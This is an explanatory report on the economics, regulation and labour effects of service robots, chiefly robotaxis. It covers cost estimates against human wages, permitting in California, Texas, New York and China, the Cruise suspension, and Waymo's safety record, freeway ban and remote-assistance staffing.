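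These proportions come from factories, where an arm is useless without a workstation arranged around it. The guide lists mobile robots that move goods around warehouses at $25,000 to $150,000 for the machine and $50,000 to $200,000 for the system, so the machine is at least half of the total. A robot that only has to move around needs no gripper or fixtures. Patrol and delivery robots may therefore be cheaper to install, as well as technically easier, than robots that handle objects.

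The assumed lifetime can change the result just as much. The *ROI Robot System Value Calculator*, a tool on a robotics trade association's website, spreads the cost over 20 years and puts maintenance at 5 percent a year. With those assumptions, the illustrative robot's cost falls from $21 to $11. Twenty years may be reasonable for a robot arm that is bolted to a factory floor and repeats one movement, but not for a machine that drives over kerbs in the rain or whose software may be obsolete in five years.

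### The work for which robots are already cheaper

Legate-Yang and Massenkoff estimated such costs across the whole US economy in Anthropic's September 2026 study. According to 中村 (2026) in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, the study added up the costs of purchase, installation, maintenance, power and human supervision, then compared the yearly cost of getting the same amount of work from robots and from people. It held wages and the content of jobs fixed.

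Robots were cheaper than workers for tasks that take up 0.3 percent of working time. Robots can do tasks that take up 34 percent of working time in at least some setting, so they are cheaper for less than 1 percent of the hours they could technically cover. In a workforce of about 155 million employees, 0.3 percent equals the working time of fewer than half a million people. That time may be spread across many jobs, so it can't be read as the number of jobs robots could take.

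As 中村 points out, the study relied on Claude for costs and working time as well as capabilities, and in some cases inferred what robots can do from examples of similar work. Nobody measured the costs in workplaces. The result is also very sensitive to robot prices. 최 reports that if robots were 20 percent cheaper, they would be competitive for 0.8 percent of working time. So if Claude's estimates of robot prices are a quarter too high, the true figure is already 0.8 percent, nearly three times the published one. An error of that size would not be surprising. It is safer to conclude only that robots are cheaper than workers for very little work, probably less than 1 percent of working time.

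### Forty years, or far fewer

Anthropic also projects that if robot prices keep falling at their past rate, the cost-competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. According to 최, prices have fallen by about 3 percent a year. At that rate, a robot in 40 years would cost about 30 percent of what it costs today (0.97^40).

As a rough estimate, if the whole cost of a robot falls in line with its price, a drop to 30 percent of today's price would make robots competitive at tasks where they now cost up to about 3.4 times as much as people. Those tasks make up 10 percent of working time. Robots can technically do tasks that make up another 24 percent, but their cost relative to people must be even higher for those. Welding together with the tasks around it, where a robot costs about five times as much as a worker, would take around 53 years to become competitive.

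The 40 years depend almost entirely on the 3 percent, however.

| Yearly fall in price | Price after 10 years, as a share of today's | Years to reach 30 percent of today's price |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 percent | 74 percent | 40 |
| 5 percent | 60 percent | 24 |
| 10 percent | 35 percent | 12 |
| 20 percent | 11 percent | 5.5 |

The past price trend comes mostly from industrial arms, so it may be a poor guide to humanoids, which are only now entering mass production. The Effective Altruism Forum post *We don't even measure national robotic labor capacity* gives a rough estimate that the price of a humanoid would fall from about $100,000 to between $20,000 and $25,000 if Chinese factories made more than a million of them. That is a bigger fall than the historical trend would produce in 40 years, and it could happen sooner. But it depends on orders for a million humanoids, which are unlikely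 until the robots are useful.

Cheaper hardware also lowers the hourly cost less than one might expect from the table. If the price of the illustrative robot fell by 70 percent, the cost of an equivalent human hour would fall only from $21 to $14, because upkeep and supervision would cost as much as before. Installation could keep costs up too, because a company that pays an engineer to fit each robot to its site would pay the same for that work even if the robot were cheaper.

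Improvements in speed are worth more than gradual price declines. If new software let the same robot work at a person's pace, the cost would halve to $10.50. If all costs, including the supervisor's, fell by 3 percent a year, the same saving would take 23 years. Rising wages would also bring parity closer. If wages rose by 1 percent a year while robot costs fell by 3 percent, robots would reach the same cost relative to workers in 30 years instead of 40.

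Legate-Yang and Massenkoff recognise much of this. According to 中村, they allow that mass production and better capabilities could narrow the gap, and they also calculated results for faster progress. The 40-year figure is best read as the result of one trend continuing, so it is weak evidence that a 25-year-old janitor's job is safe until retirement.

### The awkward case of driving

The 0.3 percent figure seems too low, because companies already sell robotaxi rides. Taxi drivers, shuttle drivers and chauffeurs hold 455,700 jobs, or just under 0.3 percent of US employment, so passenger driving alone would account for almost all of it. That would leave almost no room for packing, which 최 names as cost-competitive. Light truck drivers are another 0.6 percent of employees, and even if they drive for only half their hours, their driving would account for another 0.3 percent.

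Legate-Yang and Massenkoff therefore cannot have found machines cheaper for most driving, although drivers have the highest exposure in their ranking.

Selling a ride shows that a passenger will pay the fare, but not that the fare covers the car, the depot and the remote staff. A company with patient investors can lose money on every trip for years to win a market, so the cost per ride is a better test than whether the company has paying customers.

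National averages also hide differences between places. A robotaxi company chooses where it operates, and it has every reason to begin in dense, expensive cities where cars are busy from morning until late at night. The national figure for "driving passengers" also covers a minibus in rural Nebraska that makes two trips a day. A machine can be far too expensive for the task as a whole but already cheaper in the few places that account for a large share of fares. The 0.3 percent is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to driving in a particular city. An Anthropic representative quoted by 최 expects physical automation to appear first in areas such as transport and logistics, where robots are already established.

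### Why firms leave work to people

Computer vision, the software that interprets images, showed a similar gap between what machines could do and what was worth automating. Svanberg and colleagues (2024), whose study Sartor and colleagues cite, found that US firms could profitably automate only a minority of visual tasks at the costs of the time, about 23 percent when measured by the wages paid for those tasks.

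Bakers spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients by eye. In a small bakery with five bakers each earning $48,000 a year, for example, automating those checks would save at most $14,400 a year, much less than it would cost to develop and run the system. A chain with hundreds of bakeries could spread the same development cost over all of them.

The 23 percent figure is out of date, because general AI models can now inspect a photograph of flour without anyone training a special system. Robots have not had a similar drop in cost. As 中村 notes, software can be copied to many users, but somebody has to build, install and maintain each robot. A restaurant with two hours of dishwashing a day can use a robot for 730 hours a year, so the illustrative robot costs $88 for each human hour it replaces. A chain can spread the cost of designing the robot across its restaurants, but it can't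 easily share one robot among forty kitchens.

Chaddha and Minevich propose that robot companies sell work instead of robots, so that a restaurant pays only for what the machine gets done. This moves the risk of idle hours from the restaurant to the robot company, which has to charge enough to cover them. The arrangement saves money only if the robot can work for somebody else during those hours. A robotaxi does this all day by driving to the next passenger, and a sidewalk robot can move between restaurants on the same street, but a dishwashing robot stays in the kitchen, idle until dinner.

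Firms also need people who can set up the machines. Sartor and colleagues cite Berger and Armstrong (2022), who show that deployment cost and integration time remain major barriers relative to hardware cost. Sartor and colleagues add a third barrier, the skill needed to program and maintain a system. Robots that learn from examples could reduce all three. If they do, small employers such as a 40-room hotel should benefit most, because they have no robotics engineer.

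Even very cheap automation can spread slowly. Companies can use language models without having to buy, charge or park a machine. Sartor and colleagues cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found that these models could do about half of the tasks within their reach at least as well as an average person, and Yu and colleagues (2026), who found AI deeply integrated in only 11 percent of S&P 500 companies.

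## Checking laws, permits and organised opposition

The third test, permission, covers who must approve a machine before it does the work and who can stop it afterwards. Machines that work on public roads and pavements face far more of these obstacles than machines on private property. For example, a cleaning contractor can use a floor scrubber the same night it buys one, but a company needs approval from two state agencies before it can sell driverless rides in San Francisco.

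### How California approves a robotaxi

In the United States, the federal government regulates how vehicles are built, and states regulate how they operate on the road. A robotaxi based on an ordinary car generally needs no special federal approval, because the manufacturer certifies that the car meets safety standards. A vehicle with no steering wheel needs an exemption. *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk, 2026) reported that federal regulators had cleared Amazon's Zoox to charge for rides in such vehicles. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 of them over two years, but it still needs state and local approval.

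In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers in it. A new company goes through these steps:

1. It gets a DMV permit to test with a safety driver, and has to show that it could pay a $5 million court judgment.
2. After 50,000 test miles, it applies to test with nobody at the wheel. It tells the DMV where and when the cars will operate, how it will monitor them and how police should deal with them.
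3. After another 50,000 miles, it applies for a deployment permit. The application includes a safety case, which is a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe.
4. It gets a passenger-carrier permit from the commission. With this and a testing permit, it can join a pilot programme and carry passengers, but only for free.
5. Once it has the DMV deployment permit, it asks the commission for permission to charge fares. It has to explain how it will protect passengers, including disabled passengers, when there is no driver to help them.

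The mileage requirements and the safety case come from the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The law firm Covington (2026) says the regulations leave the commission's separate requirements unchanged.

A company that wants to expand its service area goes back to the California DMV and then, if the change affects its passenger safety plan, to the California Public Utilities Commission. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company.

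| Area Waymo asked to serve | Filed with commission | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---:|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | Dec 12, 2022 | Aug 10, 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | Jan 19, 2024 | Mar 1, 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | Mar 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 |
| More of Northern and Southern California | Jan 28, 2026 | Aug 14, 2026 | 198 |

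The DMV had approved the latest expansion in November 2025, almost nine months before the other agency did. This delayed Waymo, but not for long compared with a taxi driver's career.

San Diego's transit agency and its taxicab advisory committee protested against that expansion, arguing that stalled robotaxis could block trolley tracks, that taxi drivers would lose work, and that cities should have a say. Commission staff rejected both protests without deciding whether the arguments were right, because the commission's rules bar protests based on policy objections when the request follows the commission's existing orders. Taxi drivers who want to stop such a permit because they would lose their jobs therefore have to persuade the commission to change its general rules, or the legislature to change the law.

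California's regulators also have powers over companies that already hold permits. Under the 2026 rules, police can issue a notice to a company when one of its cars commits a moving violation. Emergency officials can order robotaxis out of an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The DMV can limit a fleet's size, speed, location or operation in bad weather without suspending the whole service.

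### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, obtained all the permits it needed and lost the important ones within three months. It began deploying robotaxis in San Francisco in 2022, and on August 10, 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission approved paid driverless service by both Cruise and Waymo. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles made Cruise halve its fleet.

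On October 2, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, which is normally sensible after a crash. The car dragged her about 20 feet, pinned underneath.

Cruise's representatives told regulators and the public mainly about the initial collisions and failed to mention the dragging. When the DMV learned what had happened, it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. According to *Regulating Robotaxis*, a law review article co-written by Bryant Walker Smith, who advises the State of California, the DMV gave two reasons: the cars were unsafe, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The commission then suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers. Cruise could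 still test in California with safety drivers.

Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless service in the rest of the country, although no other state had ordered it to. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million federal fine over its crash reporting, and another $500,000 after admitting it had submitted a false report. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM blamed the time and money needed to expand in a competitive market, so the suspension was probably not the only reason it stopped.

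The suspension covered only Cruise's permits. Drivers in San Francisco got some relief from Cruise, but Waymo kept its permits and continued to grow. Just over four months after the suspension, the commission let Waymo expand into Los Angeles.

The case also shows how much regulators depend on what companies tell them. *Regulating Robotaxis* criticises California for not requiring companies to report miles and crashes to the state once they had a deployment permit. The 2026 rules expand collision reporting and require data on miles travelled.

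### Texas, New York and China

Texas requires much less. Since May 28, 2026, companies have needed state authorisation to operate driverless vehicles commercially there. According to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, an applicant must acknowledge in writing that the vehicle can obey traffic laws, has insurance and a recording device, and can reach a safe state if its driving system fails. The applicant must also give the state a plan for emergency crews. The department charges no fee and sets no expiry date, and its published requirements include no minimum test mileage. Tesla's authorisation appeared in the state's records on the first day the requirement applied, according to the trade site EVMagz (2026).

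Taking an authorisation away is harder. The department has to find that a vehicle is unsafe and endangers the public, meaning it has caused or is likely to cause serious injury. A crash like Cruise's would probably meet that standard, but merely blocking traffic probably wouldn't. After such a finding, the company gets time to fix the problem and can appeal. If it requests a hearing and none is held within 60 days, it gets its authorisation back immediately.

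New York still requires a human driver for commercial service. State law requires one hand on the wheel, and companies can get exemptions only for testing, according to WGY's *Hochul Removes Self-Driving Car Expansion From State Budget* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxis outside New York City, then withdrew the plan in February 2026. Waymo's eight-car pilot in the city expired on March 31, and Zipper (2026), in *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype*, saw no eagerness from Mayor Zohran Mamdani to revive it. By June, Waymo was operating in ten other US cities, according to Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*.

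Self-driving cars can still appear on New York's streets without replacing anyone. Khalifeh (2026), in *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*, reported that Tesla was testing its cars in Manhattan and Brooklyn with a person in the driver's seat. The city's transport department did not count this as autonomous testing, so Tesla needed no permit.

China combines national guidance with permission from individual cities. In August 2022, Wuhan and Chongqing let the technology company Baidu charge for rides in cars with nobody at the wheel. National guidelines from December 2023 let driverless taxis operate under remote supervision if the city government agrees and there is at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles. Beijing's city regulation took effect in April 2025.

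That ratio also affects the cost test. A supervisor who costs $30 an hour adds $10 to the hourly cost of each vehicle when looking after three, and $3 when looking after ten. Chinese drivers also have fewer ways to object, because the law does not allow independent unions. When a Wuhan taxi company asked the authorities to limit robotaxis in 2024, Baidu's cars kept running.

### Pavements

When sidewalk robots appeared, traffic laws had categories for vehicles and pedestrians but none for the robots. In 2017, Virginia became the first US state to create one. Its law let delivery devices weighing up to 50 pounds without cargo use sidewalks at up to 10 miles an hour. Pennsylvania's 2020 law classes the robots as pedestrians and allows them to weigh up to 550 pounds and travel at up to 12 miles an hour on sidewalks.

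City rules can matter more than state ones. In 2017, San Francisco allowed sidewalk robots only for testing, with a limit of three per company and nine citywide. The robots could travel no faster than 3 miles an hour, and a person had to stay within 30 feet of them. That requirement undercut the labour saving, since the person accompanying the robot could make the delivery instead. Toronto went further in 2021 and banned the robots from pavements and cycle paths until the province adopted rules for testing them.

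Disabled people have been among the most persuasive critics of delivery robots. In 2019, Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, was crossing a busy road when a robot blocked the ramp she needed to get onto the pavement, and the lights were about to change. Its operator, Starship, paused its service there to investigate. Most pedestrians can step off the kerb to get round a stalled robot, but wheelchair users often can't, and a blind person may not know it is there. US cities are legally required to keep their pavements accessible, so they have a reason to act even if couriers don't object.

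### Guards

Most US states license security guards and the firms that employ them. In California, a guard has to pass a background check and complete 40 hours of training, starting with powers of arrest and the use of force. A patrol robot on private land usually needs only the owner's consent.

A guard has little more power to detain people than any other citizen, though shop staff in most states may briefly hold a suspected shoplifter. A robot has no such power, and an owner whose machine cornered someone could face a claim for false imprisonment. This matters at sites where the client wants someone who can intervene, but less so elsewhere, because many employers already tell their guards to observe and report without touching anyone.

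Some duties legally require a person. When a building's alarms or sprinklers fail, the owner may have to arrange a fire watch, which the widely used Life Safety Code defines as the assignment of a person or persons to an area. A robot could help with the patrol but could not meet that definition on its own.

For a patrol robot, recording is legally riskier than patrolling. Illinois requires a company to get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face, and people can sue for at least $1,000 if it doesn't. California requires consent from everyone in a confidential conversation before anyone records it. The robot's owner can avoid most of this risk by switching off face recognition and microphones, though the robot will then detect less.

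Robots need a permit to operate on public pavements. In 2017, San Francisco threatened to fine an animal charity $1,000 a day for running a security robot outside its building without a permit. A police force can more easily authorise its own robot, as New York's did for a subway trial, but companies mostly avoid needing a permit by keeping their robots in car parks and warehouses.

### Cleaning, kitchens and care

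No US agency issues a general permit for robots that clean rooms or cook. The federal workplace safety agency has no standard specific to robots, so it relies on rules about machinery and on employers' general duty to protect workers from serious hazards. Injured customers can sue, and restaurants have to show health inspectors that they can keep the equipment clean.

Manufacturers also follow voluntary safety standards, which suit wheeled robots better than legged ones. An emergency stop makes a robot arm safe by cutting its power, but a humanoid that loses power can fall on someone. An international committee has been writing a standard for robots that have to balance. Without an accepted standard, employers and insurers have good reason to keep people away from humanoids, which is possible in part of a warehouse but not in a hotel corridor.

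European law is stricter. From January 2027, the EU's new Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety systems that rely on machine learning to change their own behaviour.

Laws on care work regulate staffing as well as machines. California requires nursing homes to provide 3.5 hours of direct care per resident per day, measured in hours worked by staff. Even with a robot that lifted residents perfectly, a nursing home could not cut its aides' hours below that minimum. Hotels have no similar requirement for the number of housekeepers they employ.

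### Unions, Uber and their reasons

Drivers' groups object mainly because they expect to lose work. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents more than 20,000 taxi and ride-hail drivers, opposed Governor Hochul's plan for that reason, as Transport Topics' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion* reports. Transit workers also objected. The governor's office said the plan lacked support, so this is one of the clearest cases of organised opposition keeping robotaxis out.

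The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck and delivery drivers, have had less success in California. Labour groups have repeatedly backed bills to restrict driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one in 2023. In April 2026, the DMV allowed heavy driverless trucks on the roads, subject to 500,000 test miles at each stage. The Teamsters sued in August to repeal the rules. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the companies Aurora and Kodiak received the first test permits days later.

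Uber has become an unexpected ally of labour. It has campaigned for laws that would require robotaxi operators to run a "hybrid network" of robotaxis and human drivers (Sellers, 2026, *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*, citing the *Financial Times*). The president of 32BJ SEIU, a New York service workers' union, said that Uber and labour had sometimes been on the same side and that their pressure had helped delay robotaxis, but he wasn't counting on Uber's support to last.

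He has good reason, because Waymo can take bookings through its own app and leave Uber with no commission, while a hybrid rule would favour a company that already has plenty of drivers. Uber has also put more than $10 billion into vehicles and autonomous-driving companies. "For AVs to scale, drivers have to lose," one former executive told the newspaper.

In New Jersey, Uber's lobbyists proposed that human drivers provide at least 85 percent of each operator's rides during a three-year pilot. An operator selling 15,000 robotaxi rides a week would therefore have to arrange at least 85,000 with human drivers. Waymo calls such rules unnecessary because its cars already operate alongside human-driven ride-hail services. They do in many of its cities today, but that doesn't guarantee human drivers any particular share of future rides.

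Lobbying totals are a poor measure of this fight. Uber and Waymo spent more than $15 million lobbying New York officials in the first half of 2026, but *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying* (Jefferson, 2026) attributes $12.7 million of that to an Uber-backed group campaigning on insurance.

### Safety and passengers who cannot drive

Operators respond to the argument about jobs mainly by pointing to safety. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College in New York claimed that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's for-hire vehicles, but they retracted the report after Waymo pointed out serious flaws. In the revised version, Waymo had 62 percent fewer injury crashes and 87 percent fewer crashes causing death or serious injury, according to *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026).

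The correction is more credible because Sam Schwartz, who led the research, is a prominent sceptic of self-driving cars. But a pilot of eight cars could not have produced enough crashes for a reliable comparison, so the Waymo figures must come largely from other cities. They are good evidence that robotaxis are safer where they already run, but weaker evidence that they would be safer in midtown Manhattan in the snow.

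People who cannot drive have a more direct interest, since a robotaxi lets a blind passenger travel alone without depending on a driver's willingness to take a guide dog. The National Federation of the Blind of California and LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired supported Waymo's latest expansion, as did Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several cycling groups. The California Public Utilities Commission received 29 letters of support and two protests. Many of the letters mentioned Waymo's work with local communities, so the count partly reflects the company's efforts to win allies.

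Passengers who need help getting into the car gain much less from robotaxis than those who don't. *Regulating Robotaxis* warns that disabled people could lose out if robotaxis replace public transport that must meet stricter accessibility rules. So disability groups can reasonably support robotaxis and oppose sidewalk robots, or worry about both.

### Delay, or a different order

Capability and cost explain the order in which robots replace jobs much better than regulation does. If permits decided the order, robots would probably replace janitors and guards before drivers, because a floor scrubber needs no permit and a patrol robot on private land rarely needs one, while a robotaxi in California needs several. But companies already sell robotaxi rides in at least ten US cities, and the law isn't what keeps hotels from using robots to make beds.

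So far, the rules for robotaxis have mainly affected where they arrive first. A company that cannot operate in New York can expand in Texas or Arizona and use its safety record there to argue for entry elsewhere. Jefferson (2026), in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*, reported in September that a new Waymo-backed advocacy group with well-known New York political figures had begun campaigning for driverless cars in the state.

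A five-year delay can still protect many current drivers by giving them time to retire or find other work before robotaxis arrive. At the rate the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects, five years of openings for taxi drivers, shuttle drivers and chauffeurs would equal about 61 percent of their jobs. The share of drivers who leave will be smaller, because some jobs will open up more than once.

Local rules can hold back sidewalk robots more easily, because a company that loses access to the pavement has no alternative route. With a limit of nine robots, the threat to a city's couriers is negligible, however cheap the machines become. If many large cities adopted such limits, couriers could keep their work longer than the technology alone suggests. Similarly, a staffing minimum in nursing homes could preserve care aides' jobs even once robots can do much of the lifting.

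## Robotaxis and the work of drivers

Automation has gone further in driving passengers than in any other service job. Waymo sells rides in cars with nobody at the wheel in parts of 15 US metropolitan areas, so its cars pass the tests of capability and permission there. In November 2026, however, California barred them from its freeways, where they had repeatedly driven into closed construction zones. It is harder to tell whether the cars pass the test of cost.

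### Why driving came early

A taxi driver repeats one task all day, nearly all of it navigation, and passengers can manage the doors, belts and bags themselves. Roads are also much more orderly than hotel rooms, with lane markings, signs and rules that most people follow, and a company can map them in advance.

Every car in a fleet can also run the same software. When engineers improve how cars handle a blocked junction in Phoenix, they can send the update to Miami overnight, while human drivers each have to learn from their own mistakes. When the software can't handle a situation on a city street, the car can usually stop and request help, which a robot halfway through lifting someone out of a bath can't safely do.

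### What remains hard

Driving is hardest where the usual rules stop applying. At road works, cones mark lanes that differ from both the painted lines and the stored map. At the scene of a crash, a police officer may wave traffic through a red light. The software has to recognise the officer, interpret a gesture that varies from person to person, and follow it instead of the signal. Emergency scenes also have hoses, flares and fire engines parked across the road.

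Snow hides lane markings and makes roads slippery. Waymo's safety record does not show how well its cars drive in snow, because it covers only cities that get no appreciable snow. The company began selling rides in Denver in September 2026, so it will soon have data on driving in snow.

Pick-up points are a smaller problem, but they come up on every trip. Many human drivers will double-park for thirty seconds outside a restaurant. A company that programmed thousands of cars to do the same would break parking laws on a large scale, but if it follows those laws, its passengers have to walk to the car.

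### Who runs robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). About two-thirds of them were in three areas. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), citing Bloomberg, puts more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. Denver, San Diego, San Antonio and Tampa had only dozens each.

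In September, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, about 357,000 a week, according to state data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. California has a little over half of Waymo's fleet. If the cars elsewhere were equally busy, the national total would be roughly 630,000 rides a week. Cars in cities where the service is new are probably less busy, so 500,000 to 600,000 is more likely.

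Waymo plans a much larger fleet of 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) also mentions a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Reaching 8,000 would have required the fleet to double in about ten weeks. Quartz (2026) reported that the company also expected to pass a million rides a week by the end of the year. It will probably miss that target, since it would need nearly twice as many rides as in September.

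The service area is growing more easily than the fleet. In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles within a week across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). A larger service area doesn't replace any drivers until there are enough cars to serve it.

Tesla's service is harder to classify. Around the start of 2026, its cars in San Francisco had employees in the driver's seat, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*, so they replaced no drivers. In Austin, Tesla began removing safety monitors from some cars in January 2026, and Texas has now authorised it to operate commercially without a driver. Zoox vehicles have no steering wheel, so nobody aboard can drive them. Quartz also lists May Mobility and Avride among the companies that carry paying passengers in US cities.

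In China, Baidu reported about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in the autumn of 2025. Pony.ai then had almost 1,000 robotaxis and WeRide about 750. All three were expanding quickly, so they were probably larger a year later.

### How California closed its freeways to Waymo

Waymo started carrying passengers on freeways in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in late 2025, and later added Miami and Austin. In May 2026, it stopped freeway rides after its cars entered closed construction zones. The following month, it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents. (A robotaxi recall is often a software update that doesn't require taking the car to a garage.) Freeway rides resumed at the end of July.

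On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to get past a California Highway Patrol traffic break, in which patrol cars move slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. Video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

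On November 11, the California DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It announced the change six days later. In *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the department told the Associated Press that the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority, but kept operating on city streets.

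To get the restriction lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no timetable. The DMV's case for the restriction is strong because Waymo had already found this fault, paused the service and changed its software, and the cars still drove into closures. This suggests that the cars have a general weakness in recognising the various forms a road closure can take, which another update may not fix.

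Waymo probably won't lose many rides because of the ban. During the earlier pause, its California rides fell from a peak of about 330,000 a week in April to 315,000 in June. They averaged 288,000 in July and August, when freeway access was only beginning to return, and then reached a record in September. Other causes, such as quiet summer months, may explain part of the dip. Long trips, including many airport runs, are the most likely to go back to human drivers.

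### What the safety record covers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they were in 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas, or about 180 instead of 1,020. It estimates that crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95 percent lower, at about 3 instead of 58.

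Police never hear about many minor injuries, so Waymo raises the figure for human drivers to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 percent.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found something similar. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo had 68 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. City results ranged from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, but the four cities had only 64 crashes in total. Waymo supplied the mileage data, which it publishes voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders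 can't calculate their crash rates.

Both studies compare Waymo with all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. A comparison with taxi and ride-hail drivers would be more relevant to replacing them, but Waymo says suitable public data don't exist. The corrected Hunter College report, which used New York's for-hire vehicles as the comparison group, found a smaller reduction in injury crashes.

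Waymo's record is therefore strong evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers on the city streets where they already run. It is little evidence about freeways, because the human crash rates Waymo uses for comparison exclude them. The record also omits dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash, such as driving past a row of cones and stopping ten feet from a worker. In the quarter before the ban, Waymo's collisions per mile in California were the lowest in seven quarters. Recalls capture some of the dangerous behaviour that crash counts miss. One in December 2025 concerned Waymo cars that had passed stopped school buses.

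### The people behind the cars

About 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per agent, although the fleet count includes cars that were parked or charging.

The remote agents don't watch the cars continuously. They respond to requests from a car's software, which can use or reject their advice. Waymo has centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, but only a specialist team in the United States can move a stopped car, as Interaksyon reports in *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Tesla's remote staff can drive its cars (teleoperation) at up to 10 miles an hour.

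Senator Edward Markey asked seven autonomous vehicle companies how often remote staff step in, and all seven refused to tell him, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. California's data now provide a partial answer for Waymo, whose cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times from July to September, about 4 times per 100 rides or once every 200 miles. A Waymo car drives about 190 miles a day, so it needs this kind of help roughly once a day.

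At that rate, the February fleet would have made about 19,600 such stops a week, and the agents would have had an average of 36 minutes for each. Most replies must take far less time than that, so the agents either also handle many requests from moving cars or spend much of their shift waiting.

Waymo has a good reason to keep some remote staff idle, because many cars sometimes need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars sent a surge of requests to confirm that junctions were safe, the replies came slowly, and stalled cars blocked streets. A company with only enough staff for average demand would have handled the surge worse.

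Remote workers also make mistakes. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after one of these workers gave it incorrect information, which casts some doubt on how reliably the software rejects bad advice.

Depot work takes more people. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026) notes that each depot visit involves cleaning, safety checks, connecting the charger and charging. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a new Nashville depot, which Lyft planned to open with Waymo in October, was to employ about 70 full-time workers, half of them former ride-hail drivers. One former driver at Lyft's existing depot in the city preferred the steady hours, and another liked the work better but missed talking to passengers. Lyft arranged the interviews, so these views may not be typical.

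The number of jobs per vehicle depends on how many cars a depot serves. Nashville had a little over 100 Waymo cars in September, but a depot of this size makes sense only for a growing fleet. The table assumes that the 70 workers look after 100 to 400 cars, with 200 as the middle case. The figure for roadside crews and mechanics is also an assumption.

| Work | Full-time workers per 100 vehicles | Middle case |
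|---|---:|---:|
| Remote assistance, around the clock | 10 | 10 |
| Cleaning, charging and inspection | 18 to 70 | 35 |
| Roadside help and repair | 5 to 10 | 5 |
| **Total** | **33 to 90** | **50** |

The remote assistance figure is higher than the supervision ratio suggests because filling one post day and night takes just over four people working 40-hour weeks. Half of Waymo's remote staff work overseas, so about five of the ten remote assistance jobs are in the United States. The table leaves out managers, engineers and customer support.

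In February, Waymo's 3,000 cars gave 400,000 rides a week, or about 133 each. A driver who completes two trips an hour for 40 hours gives 80 rides a week, so 100 robotaxis did the work of about 167 full-time drivers. If a driver completes one and a half trips an hour, they did the work of about 222. In the middle case, a robotaxi fleet creates about three support jobs for every ten full-time driving jobs it could replace. Under the most extreme assumptions, it creates between 1.5 and 5.5 support jobs for every ten.

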